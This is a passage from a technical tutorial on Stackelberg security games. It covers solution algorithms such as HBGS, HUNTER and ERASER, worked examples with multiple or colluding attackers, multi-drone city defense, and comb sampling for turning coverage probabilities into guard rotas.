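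In the running example, the defender's lowest loss against A alone is 3.67 if A strikes the depot and 4.40 if A strikes the office. Against B alone, it is 7.33 if B strikes the depot and 2.20 if B strikes the office. For each attack pattern, adding the matching values for A and B gives a lower bound on the defender's loss.

| A strikes | B strikes | Bound on the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Office | 5.87 | Solved: 8.07 |
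| Office | Office | 6.60 | Solved: 8.80 |
| Depot | Depot | 11.00 | Discarded |
| Office | Depot | 11.73 | Discarded |

The method starts with the most promising pattern and finds a plan with a loss of 8.07. The next pattern's bound, 6.60, is lower, so the method has to solve that pattern too. The remaining bounds are above 8.07, so the search ends.

Bounds that treat each attacker alone are too optimistic because they ignore the conflict between attackers. The algorithm, called HBGS, therefore solves a hierarchy of games, passing the surviving patterns and their bounds from each level to the next. With eight attackers, it solves eight games with one attacker, then four with two, two with four, and finally the whole game. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the full hierarchy was faster than going straight from single attackers to the whole game, although it spent about 40% of its time on the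 small games.

With six attacker types and 30 actions for each player, HBGS took 231 seconds on average and DOBSS took 12,594. With five actions, HBGS solved games with 20 types in 16 seconds and games with 50 types, which have about $9 \times 10^{34}$ patterns, in 55 minutes. The other methods could not solve any game with more than 20 types within 24 hours. A version for guards on fixed schedules, such as air marshals on sequences of flights, solved games with 70 targets and five types in under five hours.

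HBGS keeps the best plan found so far and an upper bound on what any plan could achieve, so the defender can stop it early and know the most that plan could fall short of the optimum. In games with 6 types, 50 actions and payoffs of up to 100, the exact search took 43,727 seconds. Accepting a plan within 1 unit of the optimum reduced this to 10,639 seconds, and accepting one within 5 units reduced it to 3,131 seconds. The plans found with the 5-unit allowance were less than 2% below the optimum. This is consistent with the result that no fast method can guarantee a good approximation, because HBGS is not guaranteed to reach its tolerance quickly.

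Yin and Tambe (2012) presented a different search method, HUNTER, in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*. It fixes one attacker's target at a time, always continues from the branch with the best bound, and computes the bound with a linear program that treats each attacker's part of the game exactly. That linear program is the relaxation of MIP-p-G, which Casorrán and colleagues later formulated by adding the whole-number requirement. Yin and Tambe rejected the DOBSS relaxation, writing that its payoff could be arbitrarily large. In fact, it can never exceed the largest payoff in the tables, because the $z$ variables in DOBSS are probabilities that add up to 1 for each attacker. Their objection does apply to D2 with a loose $M$.

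Their example has two targets, one guard and two attacker types with probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. The defender earns 1 for a guard at the attacked target, and for an unguarded attack gets 0 at target 1 and −1 at target 2. The common type strikes target 1 as long as its coverage is at most 2/3, and the rare type only as long as it is at most 1/2. HUNTER proceeds as follows:

1. The relaxation proposes a coverage of 2/3 for target 1 and gives an upper bound of 0.560. At this coverage the rare type really strikes target 2, which costs the defender 1/3. The relaxation instead splits the plan into a part with coverage 1/2, where the defender earns 1/2, and a part with coverage 1, where the defender loses 1. Weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, these average to zero.
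2. Working out the attackers' true best responses to the proposed plan gives a payoff of 0.507, so the optimum lies between 0.507 and 0.560.
3. HUNTER branches on the rare type. If it strikes target 1, the bound is 0.5, below the 0.507 already in hand. If it strikes target 2, the bound is 0.507, so the plan is optimal.

The linear program that gives the bound grows with the number of attacker types, so HUNTER solves it with Benders decomposition. A master program generates a plan, and a small separate program for each attacker type computes the relaxed payoff for that plan and a linear limit on the payoff for every other plan. These limits, called cuts, are added to the master program, which then generates a new plan. The process repeats until the master program's payoff estimate matches the payoff computed by the small programs. Fixing an attacker type's target only shrinks the set of plans,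 so cuts found at one node remain valid in all the branches below it. Yin and Tambe report that HUNTER is orders of magnitude faster than DOBSS and HBGS.

### Choosing a program

The size and shape of the game decide most of the choice.

| Game | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| One attacker | One linear program per target, or MIP-p-S without whole numbers |
| A few thousand attack patterns or fewer | One linear program per pattern |
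| Every attack costs the defender a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain | The single linear program for that case |
| Tens of targets, up to about 12 attackers, few guards | MIP-p-S |
| The same, with guards for most targets | ERASER |
| Hundreds of targets and several attackers | ERASER, probably stopping early |
| Payoffs that depend on more than coverage, few assignments | MIP-p-G or DOBSS |
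| Dozens of attacker types with about five actions each | HBGS or HUNTER |

With 1,000 targets and ten attackers, MIP-p-S would need ten million of the $y$ variables, while ERASER would need 10,000 yes-or-no variables. ERASER is also the quickest to write down and check, so it makes sense to start with it and switch to MIP-p-S if the solver makes little progress in the first few minutes. Published timings come from games with random payoffs, and the timings for a defender's own game may be quite different.

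A solver that stops early reports the best plan found and a bound on the optimum. If the search in the depot and office game stopped with a plan that loses 8.07 and a bound of 7.76, the best possible plan could reduce the loss by at most 0.31. The plan found may already be optimal, as it is here, since solvers often find the best plan long before they can prove it is optimal. The absolute gap is more useful than the percentage gap, which depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. A gap of 0.31 is 3.8% of 8.07, but adding a fixed loss of 100 to every plan would lower the percentage to 0.3% without improving any plan. The defender can compare the absolute gap with the plan's improvement over the current rota.

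### Checking the answer

A wrong $M$, a mistyped payoff or the solver's rounding can all produce a plan that looks optimal and isn't. Checking one is easy even when finding it was hard:

1. Keep only the coverage from the solver's output and discard its $q$ variables, $v_i$ and $f_i$.
2. Confirm that every coverage lies between 0 and 1 and that they add up to no more than the number of guards.
3. Calculate every attacker's expected payoff at every target and note the best, along with any other target within a small margin of it.
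4. Add up the defender's payoff at those targets and compare it with the solver's figure.
5. Where an attacker is close to indifferent, repeat the sum with the choice that is worse for the defender.

With 40 targets and eight attackers, this check takes 320 small calculations, which fit in a spreadsheet. It shows whether the plan delivers the payoff the solver reported, but not whether a better plan exists. It would therefore miss the mistake with $M = 3$, because the plan with a coverage of 0.694 does lose 8.53, as the solver reported. Solving again with a larger $M$, or with MIP-p-S, would reveal the mistake.

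The check also catches harm from rounding. If the defender writes the depot's coverage as 0.89 instead of 8/9, A moves to the office and the total loss is 8.81. Instead of rounding by hand, the defender can build a margin $\delta$ into either of the programs that use $M$ by changing the left-hand side of the best-response constraint:

$$\delta(1-q_{i,t}) \le v_i - A_{i,t}(c_t) \le M(1-q_{i,t}).$$

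Each attacker must now prefer its target to every other target by at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.35$, the program for the depot and the office returns a coverage of 0.85, and A's choice no longer depends on the last decimal place.

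## Attackers who coordinate, collide or strike several targets

All the methods so far assume that the attackers are independent and that the defender's losses add up. Some links between attackers or between losses require only a small change to the objective, but others make the problem much harder.

### When a target can be lost only once

Suppose the depot and the office hold confidential papers, and attackers A and B both want to copy them. Both can copy the same papers, so a success is worth as much to each attacker as before. The defender loses 10 the first time the depot's papers leak and 6 the first time the office's do, but loses nothing more if the same papers leak again.

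The attackers still choose their targets as before, so the loss changes only when both strike the same place. Take a night when both strike the office. If the guard is at the depot, each succeeds with probability 0.8, so at least one does with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. If the guard is at the office, the figure is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. At a coverage of 8/9 for the depot, the expected loss is

$$6\left(\tfrac{8}{9} \times 0.96 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.36\right) = 5.36 .$$

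| A strikes | B strikes | Coverage that leads to this | Total loss | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Depot | 0 to 5/18 | $9.9-4.8x$ | 8.57 |
| Depot | Office | 5/18 to 8/9 | $10.2-2.4x$ | 8.07 |
| Office | Office | 8/9 to 1 | $2.16+3.6x$ | 5.36 |

The best coverage of the depot is still 8/9, which leaves A indifferent between the depot and the office, but the defender now wants A to choose the office. When the losses were additive, the defender broke A's indifference by lowering coverage to 0.85, which would now give a loss of 8.16. Raising coverage to 0.9 gives a loss of 5.40. Guarding the depot every night gives a loss of 5.76 and makes A prefer the office by a full unit.

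It is tempting to multiply the overall success probabilities instead. An attack on the office succeeds with probability 0.733 at this coverage, which suggests that at least one of two succeeds with probability $1 - 0.267^2 = 0.929$, for a loss of 5.57. This is wrong because both attackers meet the same guard, or both find none, so their successes tend to come together. (If A came on Monday and B on Tuesday, and the defender drew the guard's position afresh each night, 5.57 would be right.)

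The loss from any one pattern is still linear in coverage, so solving one linear program per pattern still works with a new objective. If $h$ equally skilled attackers strike the same target, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-u)^h$ without a guard and $1-(1-p)^h$ with a guard. ERASER needs larger changes, because the loss due to A now depends on where B goes. The defender can add a yes-or-no variable for each target and each number of attackers who might strike it, from zero up. With 40 targets and eight attackers, this adds 360 variables to the original 320.

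### One attacker with several strikes

A single organisation may also attack several places at once, as in the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, studied an attacker who strikes a fixed number, k, of different targets and whose payoffs from them add up. The attacker's best response is to strike the k targets with the highest expected payoffs.

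The defender's problem is less simple. Against one strike, and with guards who can protect any target, the best plan minimises the attacker's highest payoff. This rule can fail when there are several strikes. Suppose B has two strikes and the only targets are the depot and the office. B hits both wherever the guard is, and expects $5.2 + 2.4x$ in total. This total is smallest when the guard always stays at the office, but the defender then loses 10.20. Keeping the guard at the depot raises B's payoff but lowers the defender's loss to 7.80.

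The best commitment can also differ sharply from the Nash equilibrium plan once the attacker has two strikes, for example when there are three targets and one guard.

| Target | Defender, guarded / unguarded | Attacker, guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 / −5 | 8 / 10 |
| 2 | −9 / −10 | 0 / 4 |
| 3 | 0 / −1 | 2 / 3 |

The attacker always strikes target 1. If the two sides move at the same time, the guard should be there too, because he saves 2 at target 1 and at most 1 anywhere else. The second strike then falls on target 2, and the defender loses 13. A defender who can commit loses only 4.50, by putting the guard at target 2 a quarter of the time. The attacker then expects 3 at target 2, no more than at target 3, and strikes targets 1 and 3 (with the tie broken in the defender's favour). This plan would fail without commitment. Since nobody attacks target 2 any more, the defender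 would want to send the guard back to target 1, and the attacker would know it.

### Why the Nash equilibrium is the easier of the two

Korzhyk and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for the Nash equilibrium, and Korzhyk works through an example in his thesis. For each target, the algorithm tracks the attacker's expected payoff and the defender's expected gain from a guard, which is the probability of an attack times the difference a guard makes to the defender if the target is attacked. In equilibrium the attacker strikes the targets with the highest expected payoff, the defender guards those with the highest expected gain, and each side randomises only among targets tied for its last attack or guard.

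The algorithm starts with no guards and gradually adds guard time while keeping both conditions true. The example has four targets, three guards and two strikes. The targets are worth 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the attacker when unguarded, and nothing when guarded, except the second, which is still worth 1. A guard at an attacked target saves the defender 1, 2, 3 and 0.5, in the same order.

1. With no guards, the attacker strikes targets 1 and 2.
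2. A guard saves more at target 2, so the first guard time goes there. At a coverage of 1/3 the attacker expects 3 from target 2, the same as from target 3. Any more would drive the attacker away, and the guard would have no reason to be there.
3. The attacker shifts some probability from target 2 to target 3, until it strikes them with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. A guard now saves 1.2 at either.
4. Guard time goes to both targets in equal amounts, until the attacker expects only 2 from each, the same as from target 4. The coverages are 2/3 and 1/3, which uses up exactly one guard.

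Eight more such phases use up the other two guards. For targets 1 to 4, the final coverages are 0.81, 1, 0.68 and 0.52, and the attack probabilities are 0.3, 1, 0.1 and 0.6. The attacker always strikes target 2, although it always has a guard, because even then it is worth slightly more than the others.

Each phase takes one pass through the targets, and with $n$ targets there are at most $6n$ phases. In Korzhyk's tests, games with 300 targets took less than a second. He also proves that any equilibrium strategy of the defender is a best response to any equilibrium strategy of the attacker, so the defender need not guess which equilibrium the attacker will play. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, later sorted the equilibria into seven types and gave explicit formulas for each. Their method takes more steps than the earlier algorithm, a number proportional to $n^3$,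 but shows the structure of an equilibrium more clearly.

None of this helps when the attacker can observe the defender's strategy. Finding the best commitment is then NP-hard, even with a single guard, because the defender has to choose which attacks to deter. The proof uses the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Each item becomes a target. If the item has weight $w$ and value $v$, attacking its target gives the attacker $w$ when it is unguarded and $w-1$ when it is guarded, and the defender loses $v$ either way. There are also as many worthless targets as items, and the attacker has one strike per item. Covering an item's target with probability $w$ reduces the attacker's expected payoff there to zero, so the attacker strikes a worthless target instead. Deterring that attack therefore uses $w$ of the guard's time and prevents a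 loss of $v$.

Suppose deterring attacks on three targets takes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 of a guard's time and saves 10, 8 and 7 respectively. Deterring the first attack saves the most per unit of guard time, but the remaining 0.4 is too little to deter another. Deterring the other two saves 15 instead of 10. With many targets, such combinations make the problem hard. This hardness is weak, meaning that it depends on payoffs with many digits. Korzhyk reports a method that is fast for payoffs with few digits in the special case where, as here, guards don't change the defender's payoffs.

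When the number of strikes is small, the defender can solve one linear program for every set of targets the attacker might choose. Two strikes on 100 targets give 4,950 programs, but twelve strikes give about $10^{15}$. A mixed-integer program avoids the list. Let $a$ be the number of strikes, $q_t$ be 1 if the attacker strikes target $t$, $\theta$ be the lowest payoff worth a strike, and $L_t(c_t) \ge 0$ be the defender's expected loss from an attack on $t$. With $m$ guards, each able to protect any one target, the program is

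$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_t \ell_t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \ell_t \ge L_t(c_t) - M(1-q_t), \qquad \ell_t \ge 0 && \text{for every } t,\\
& \theta - M(1-q_t) \le A_t(c_t) \le \theta + M q_t && \text{for every } t,\\
& \textstyle\sum_t q_t = a, \quad q_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t c_t \le m, \quad 0 \le c_t \le 1 .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line puts every attacked target at or above the threshold and every other target at or below it. There is one yes-or-no variable per target, however many strikes the attacker has.

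### Losses that depend on which targets fall together

The program above does not work if the damage from two targets differs from the sum of the separate damages, because coverage alone then no longer determines the expected loss. Losing one of a town's two power lines, for example, may do little harm. Suppose each line has a guard half of the time, and guards always stop attacks. If one guard alternates between the lines, an attacker who strikes both never cuts off the town. If two guards are both present on half of the days and both absent on the rest, the attacker cuts it off half of the time.

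Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, use a network of 20 nodes to show how misleading the sum of the losses from removing single nodes can be. They value a network by adding up the squares of the sizes of its connected parts, so the intact network is worth $20^2 = 400$. Removing node 3 cuts off one other node and leaves $18^2 + 1^2 = 325$, a loss of 75. Removing node 4 causes the same loss, while removing node 1 or node 2 alone causes a loss of only 39. But nodes 1 and 2 together connect the two halves of the network, so removing both leaves two parts of nine nodes each, worth $2 \times 9^2 = 162$, a loss of 238.

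| Nodes attacked | Sum of the separate losses | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 78 | 238 |
| 3 and 4 | 150 | 142 |

The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and the defender can protect one pair at a time. The best plan makes both pairs equally attractive to the attacker. With the sums, the defender protects nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.34, which makes the expected loss about 51 for either pair ($78 \times 0.66$ and $150 \times 0.34$). With the true losses, the probability is 0.63 and the expected loss is 89. A defender who followed the first plan in the real network would expect to lose 51 but would lose 157 on average, because the attacker would target nodes 1 and 2.

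Wang and Shroff prove that, in general, the game is as hard as choosing which targets to guard on a single night when the benefit of covering one may depend on which others are covered. A polynomial-time method for either problem gives one for the other. So the game is easy for some networks, including trees, and hard for others. The result covers guards of different kinds, such as air marshals who can take only certain flights. A defender could also replace the game with an additive one, and Clanin and Bhattacharya show that every non-additive game has a single nearest additive game by their measure. But nodes 1 and 2 cannot be worth 39 each and 238 together in an additive game, so the replacement is safest when the links between targets are weak.

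### Attackers who get in each other's way

So far the attackers have ignored one another. Suppose instead that A and B scare each other off if they choose the same target, and neither takes anything. Each attacker's best target then depends on the other's, so the defender has to predict which targets the two will choose. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium between the attackers, given the defender's plan.

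Say the guard is always at the depot. A expects 3 from the depot and 4 from the office if B is elsewhere, and B expects 1.2 and 6.4 if A is elsewhere. There are three equilibria:

- A strikes the depot and B the office. The defender loses 7.80.
- A strikes the office and B the depot. The defender again loses 7.80.
- Both randomise. A goes to the depot with probability 0.16 and B with probability 0.43. They collide more than half of the time, and the defender loses 3.52.

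As with ties, an optimistic defender assumes the best of these equilibria and a pessimistic one the worst. Here both defenders would keep the guard at the depot but expect very different losses. The optimistic figure is hard to believe, since A and B both do worse when they randomise than in either of the other equilibria and could avoid this by coordinating beforehand. In other games the two assumptions lead to different plans, as in the example by Coniglio and colleagues.

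Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2017), in *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers*, state that the general problem is hard even to approximate. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader a payoff within a polynomial factor, in the game's size, of the best possible. This holds for both the optimistic and the pessimistic case, even in polymatrix games.

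Approximation is already NP-hard with two followers, because the followers affect each other. This is true even if the leader has only one action and therefore nothing to decide. The optimistic problem is then to find the equilibrium of a two-player game that is best for the leader. Conitzer and Sandholm showed how to turn a logical formula into a two-player game that always has one default equilibrium and has others only if the formula can be satisfied. If the leader earns 1 in those others and a millionth in the default one, any method that guaranteed a thousandth of the best payoff could be used to decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. A smaller default payoff rules out smaller guarantees in the same way. Swapping the leader's two payoffs gives the same result for the pessimistic case.

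The two cases also need different methods. In the optimistic case, the leader can pick whichever equilibrium is best for the leader, so Basilico and colleagues use a single program to choose the leader's plan and the followers' equilibrium together. The program multiplies the players' probabilities, so it is neither linear nor convex, and a general solver has to divide the space of plans into smaller and smaller pieces. With one leader and two followers, they found exact solutions for up to nine actions per player in general games and 15 in polymatrix games. With more than 40 actions, the solvers could still find plans, but with an optimality gap of up to about 35%.

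In the pessimistic case the leader cannot choose the equilibrium, and the single program no longer works. The method instead tries plans one at a time, computing the worst equilibrium for each exactly and using the results so far to guess which plan to try next. It finds a plan with a known guarantee but does not show how much better another plan might be.

A defender can often simplify the problem by assuming that attackers do not randomise. In the optimistic case, it is then enough again to solve one linear program per attack pattern, with the constraint that no attacker gains by changing target while the others keep theirs. Alternatively, the defender can assume that a mediator privately advises each attacker where to strike, and that no attacker gains by ignoring the advice. Basilico and colleagues note that the leader's problem can then be solved in polynomial time. Every Nash equilibrium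 among the attackers also satisfies this assumption, so the solution gives an upper bound, quick to compute, on what an optimistic defender can achieve.

### Attackers who join forces

Criminal groups may cooperate instead of colliding. Poachers, for instance, share the costs of storing and transporting ivory. Two lines of work from 2016 propose different ways for the defender to respond.

In *Coalitional Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016), the defender cuts links between groups, for example by freezing bank accounts or watching a border crossing. Each group has skills that it can use in a limited number of attacks, and each type of target requires a set of skills. Groups can pool their skills if a chain of links connects them. A coalition can always do at least as much as its parts, so the model assumes that all connected groups join together. The defender minimises the sum of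 the cost of the cuts and the value of the attacks that the remaining coalitions can carry out.

Suppose one group has weapons, a second has money and a third knows the city. The second group is linked to both of the others, and each group can take part in only one attack. The defender loses 6 from an attack that needs weapons and money, and 10 from one that also needs knowledge of the city. Cutting the link between the first and second groups costs the defender 5, and cutting the link between the second and third costs 3. With no cuts, the defender loses 10. Cutting the link between the second and third groups still allows the smaller attack, for a total loss of 9. Cutting the link between the first and second prevents both attacks, for a total loss of 5.

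With many groups, finding a coalition's best set of attacks is NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the defender's best set of cuts unless P equals NP. Guo and colleagues therefore use a search that adds coalitions to the program only as needed.

The other remedy leaves the links alone and makes collusion unprofitable for one partner. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) describes this as playing off the self-interest of individual adversaries. In the depot and office example, suppose A and B can agree to pool their takings and share them equally, and that working together brings them an extra 2.3, all at the defender's expense. The attacker who would earn more alone gives up half of the difference between their solo earnings and receives half of the extra gain, so that attacker refuses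 to collude if the difference is larger than 2.3.

If the defender covers the depot on 8/9 of nights, A expects 3.67 alone and B expects 5.87. The difference is only 2.20, so they collude, and the defender's loss rises from 8.07 to 10.37. The defender can prevent this by making their expected payoffs less equal. At a coverage just below 47.2%, A expects about 6.17 and B about 3.87, so A has no reason to share. The defender then loses 9.07, which is 1.00 more than if collusion were impossible but 1.30 less than if they colluded at 8/9. Collusion is easiest at a coverage of 68.5%, where A and B expect the same payoff.

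The calculation assumes that the attackers reason the same way. In experiments with human subjects, Gholami and colleagues found that people are far from rational when they decide whether to collude. They point to inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, which might lead a better-placed partner to accept an equal split that earns them less money. Plans based on a model of this imperfect reasoning worked better than plans for perfectly rational attackers. A defender should therefore make the difference in the attackers' prospects larger than the calculation requires, if this reduces the defender's payoff only slightly.

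### Defending a city from several drones

An attack with several drones combines many of these difficulties, because one attacker controls all the drones, each can strike more than once, and the defender can react during the attack. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models a city as a graph whose nodes are possible targets and whose edges join neighbouring targets. Each attacking drone has a limited number of strikes and enough battery for a limited number of moves. The defender's drones move over the same graph and destroy any attacking drone they meet.

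The attacker fixes every flight path in advance, knowing the defender's probabilities but not where the defending drones are. The defender learns an attacking drone's position only after its first strike, and can then chase it. The defender therefore commits to choosing at random among plans that cover every situation, and there are far too many such plans to list. If every battery lasts for a single move, this game is the same as the one with several strikes, so the problem is NP-hard.

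Their method, S2D2, breaks the problem into three steps.

1. **Divide the city.** The method groups valuable nodes that lie close together into neighbourhoods, which should be too far apart for a drone to cross from one to another and still do serious damage.
2. **Solve each neighbourhood.** It works out the best play for one attacking drone against one defending drone that is present with a given probability. It repeats this for several probabilities, because an attacking drone that is unlikely to meet a defender takes the most profitable route, and one that is likely to meet a defender may take a different route.
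3. **Share out the drones.** Each neighbourhood becomes a single target in a game with several strikes, and a mixed-integer program finds the probability of defending each one. The payoffs are no longer linear in coverage, so the program joins up the results of the second step with straight lines.

If the division meets four conditions, S2D2 guarantees that both sides are within $2AP\delta + 2\varepsilon'$ of their best results. Here $A$ is the number of attacking drones, $P$ is the number of strikes each carries, $\delta$ is the value below which the method ignores a target, and $\varepsilon'$ is the error in the second step. For four drones with four strikes each, the first term is $32\delta$. If targets have values from 1 to 5 and $\delta$ is 1, that term is 32, while all 16 strikes together could destroy targets worth at most 80.

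The conditions are also very demanding. One defending drone must reduce the damage in its neighbourhood to a tiny fraction of the damage in an undefended one. With the 32 neighbourhoods S2D2 used for four defending drones, the attacker's gain would have to fall below 0.15% of the undefended figure. Mutzari and colleagues accept that the definition is restrictive. When no suitable division exists, S2D2 groups the nodes with a standard clustering method and offers no guarantee, so the only support for it is experimental.

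S2D2 was tested on the street networks of 80 cities, from about 2,000 to 277,000 nodes, with randomly assigned values. It was compared with a simple rule that spreads the defending drones in proportion to the value at stake and sends each one after the nearest attacker it can stop. The simple rule lost 2.84 times as much as S2D2 on average, but S2D2 took about 15 times as long to run on large cities, up to 3.5 hours for the largest.

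For six more realistic cases, seven security officials rated types of building from 1 to 5. Government leadership buildings, security installations and power plants got the highest ratings. The simple rule lost about a third more than S2D2 on average, but it beat S2D2 in one city, seemingly because S2D2's second step used only three probabilities (0, 0.5 and 1). With ten probabilities, S2D2 did better in all six cases. In both sets of tests, S2D2 also computed the attacker's moves, so the results do not show how either defence would fare against an attacker who found a better reply.

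Running time depends mostly on how far the attackers can fly. In one city of 28,671 nodes, S2D2 took three to four minutes with four to 12 defending drones. Raising the battery life from seven moves to eight increased the time from about 17 minutes to 66, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with battery life. For drones so fast that distance hardly matters, Mutzari and colleagues suggest ignoring movement and treating the attack as $A \times P$ simultaneous strikes. They recommend the 2011 algorithm for that game, but it finds a Nash equilibrium, so a defender whose attacker knows the plan would still need the mixed-integer program.

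## Turning coverage into a rota

A solver returns a probability for each target, but guards need to know where to go each night. With one guard this is easy. For a coverage of 0.85 at the depot, the defender draws a random whole number from 1 to 20 each afternoon and sends the guard to the depot if it is 17 or lower, and to the office otherwise.

A defender with two or more guards has to draw their positions together. Suppose two guards protect four targets that need coverage of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which adds up to 2. If each guard independently picked a target with half these probabilities (0.35, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15), both would be at the same target on 27.5% of nights, and the coverage of target 1 would be 0.58 instead of 0.7. Coverage is implementable if some probability distribution over assignments of guards to targets produces exactly that coverage at every target.

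### Sampling with a comb

When the guards are identical and each can protect any one target, a coverage can be implemented if its values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most the number of guards. Casorrán and colleagues prove this algebraically. A sampling method proves it more directly and also produces the rota. Xu, Jiang and colleagues call this method comb sampling in *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015).

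1. Lay the coverages end to end on a line. Target 1 takes the stretch from 0 to 0.7, target 2 from 0.7 to 1.3, target 3 from 1.3 to 1.7, and target 4 from 1.7 to 2.
2. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1.
3. Send the guards to the targets at $r$ and $r+1$. With more guards, continue with $r+2$, $r+3$ and so on, like the teeth of a comb.

| Random number | First guard | Second guard | Probability |
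|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Target 1 | Target 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Target 1 | Target 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 to 1 | Target 2 | Target 4 | 0.3 |

Target 1 has a guard with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, target 2 with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the other two with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. The method works for any such coverage. The teeth are one unit apart and no stretch is longer than one unit, so two guards never land on the same target, and a tooth falls on each stretch with probability equal to the stretch's length. If the coverages add up to less than the number of guards, a tooth sometimes falls beyond the end of the line, and that guard is off duty that night.

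### How many assignments a rota needs

The comb used three of the six possible assignments. With $n$ targets, the defender never needs more than $n+1$ assignments, however many are possible. The probabilities of the assignments must satisfy $n+1$ equations, one for the coverage of each target and one that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If more than $n+1$ probabilities are positive, there are more unknowns than equations, so the defender can shift probability between those assignments, keeping every equation satisfied, until one probability reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most $n+1$ positive probabilities. With 100 targets and 10 guards, a rota therefore needs at most 101 of the $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible assignments. The argument doesn't depend on which assignments the guards can carry out, so it also holds when their duties are complicated.

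However, seeing one guard in a short rota can reveal where the others are. Under the rota above, anyone who sees a guard at target 4 knows that targets 1 and 3 are unguarded. Xu and colleagues measure the harm this can do in a game with four targets and two guards, where the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. At targets 1 and 2, the defender gets 1 if the attacked target is guarded and −2 if it is not. At targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. The best coverage guards targets 1 to 4 with probabilities 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0. If the attacker can always see whether target 1 has a guard, the defender's payoff also depends on which rota produces the coverage.

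| Rota with the same coverage | Defender's payoff after the leak |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 on two nights in three, otherwise 3 and 4 | −1.33 |
| Comb, with the targets in numerical order | −1.33 |
| Comb, with the targets in a new random order each night | −1.00 |
| All six pairs, with the probabilities that Xu and colleagues choose | −0.89 |

Shuffling the targets before each draw helps here and has no drawback. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) calls rotas with few assignments a poor choice under surveillance and proposes the most random rota that gives the required coverage. A defender who is sure of the leak should change the coverage too. Xu and colleagues find that always guarding target 1 and randomising the other guard reduces the loss to 0.33, but also show that a key step in computing such plans is NP-hard, even for these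 simple guards.

### Coverage with no rota behind it

When guards differ in which targets they can protect, the program needs more than a limit on total coverage. Suppose one of the two guards is a dog team that can work only at targets 1 and 2. Coverage of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 still adds up to 2, but the other guard would have to supply all 1.5 of the coverage at targets 3 and 4, and one guard can supply at most 1.

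Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, avoid this by giving the program a separate unknown for the probability that each guard is at each target. Each guard's probabilities may add up to at most 1, and so may each target's. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem on matrices then guarantees that a matching rota exists, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. The coverage of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 meets these limits, because the first guard in the comb's rota visits only targets 1 and 2, so the dog team can take that guard's place.

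The same approach fails once a patrol covers more than one target. The smallest example from Korzhyk and colleagues has four targets and two patrols. The first patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the second covers either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Every target lies on one route of each patrol, so if each patrol takes each of its routes half of the time, adding the probabilities gives every target a coverage of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But whichever routes the patrols take, they overlap at one target and miss another. They protect only three targets on any night, so the best equal coverage is 0.75.

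The error carries over into the payoff. Suppose the defender loses 8 from every unguarded attack and nothing from a guarded one. The program then computes an expected loss of 0, but an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible will strike a target with coverage of at most 0.75, so the defender's expected loss is at least 2.

### Which duties are easy to plan for

Korzhyk and colleagues worked out when a polynomial-time method exists for one attacker who strikes once. They assume that a guard who can protect several targets together can also protect any subset of them.

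| What one guard can protect at a time | Identical guards | Guards who differ |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Easy | Easy |
| A pair, with one target from each of two groups | Easy | NP-hard |
| Any permitted pair | Easy | NP-hard |
| Three or more targets | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Air marshals are the standard example of pairing targets from two groups, since each marshal takes one outbound flight and one return flight. The hard cases stay hard even when the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

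For identical guards and permitted pairs, adding up route probabilities can still overstate the coverage that guards can provide. In one example, three guards seem able to protect six targets all the time but can never protect more than five at once. The best plan can still be found quickly, because the defender can work with whole assignments and generate only the useful ones, and finding a useful one is a matching problem with a fast solution. With three targets per guard, this step becomes the hard problem of deciding whether a given number of three-target routes can cover every target without overlapping. A defender who gets 1 for every attack on a guarded target and 0 otherwise can guarantee 1 only if such a set of routes exists, so any method that found the best plan would also solve this problem.

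*The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) tests all of these cases by giving every target a weight of zero or more and finding the single assignment that protects the most weight. This can be done in polynomial time for all weights if and only if the best commitment against one attacker can be found in polynomial time for all payoffs. Whether the problem is easy in general therefore depends on which assignments are possible, not on the payoffs. If the guards are identical and each protects one target, the best assignment covers the heaviest targets. If single-target guards differ, the test is a matching problem, and for longer routes it becomes a covering problem, which is NP-hard.

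A game with particular payoffs can be easy to solve even when the test is hard. Xu gives the example of a network where a road links every pair of junctions, a guard at a junction protects all the roads that meet there, and all the roads matter equally. Finding the best junctions to guard is NP-hard when the roads have arbitrary weights, but in this game the defender can simply choose junctions at random with equal probability.

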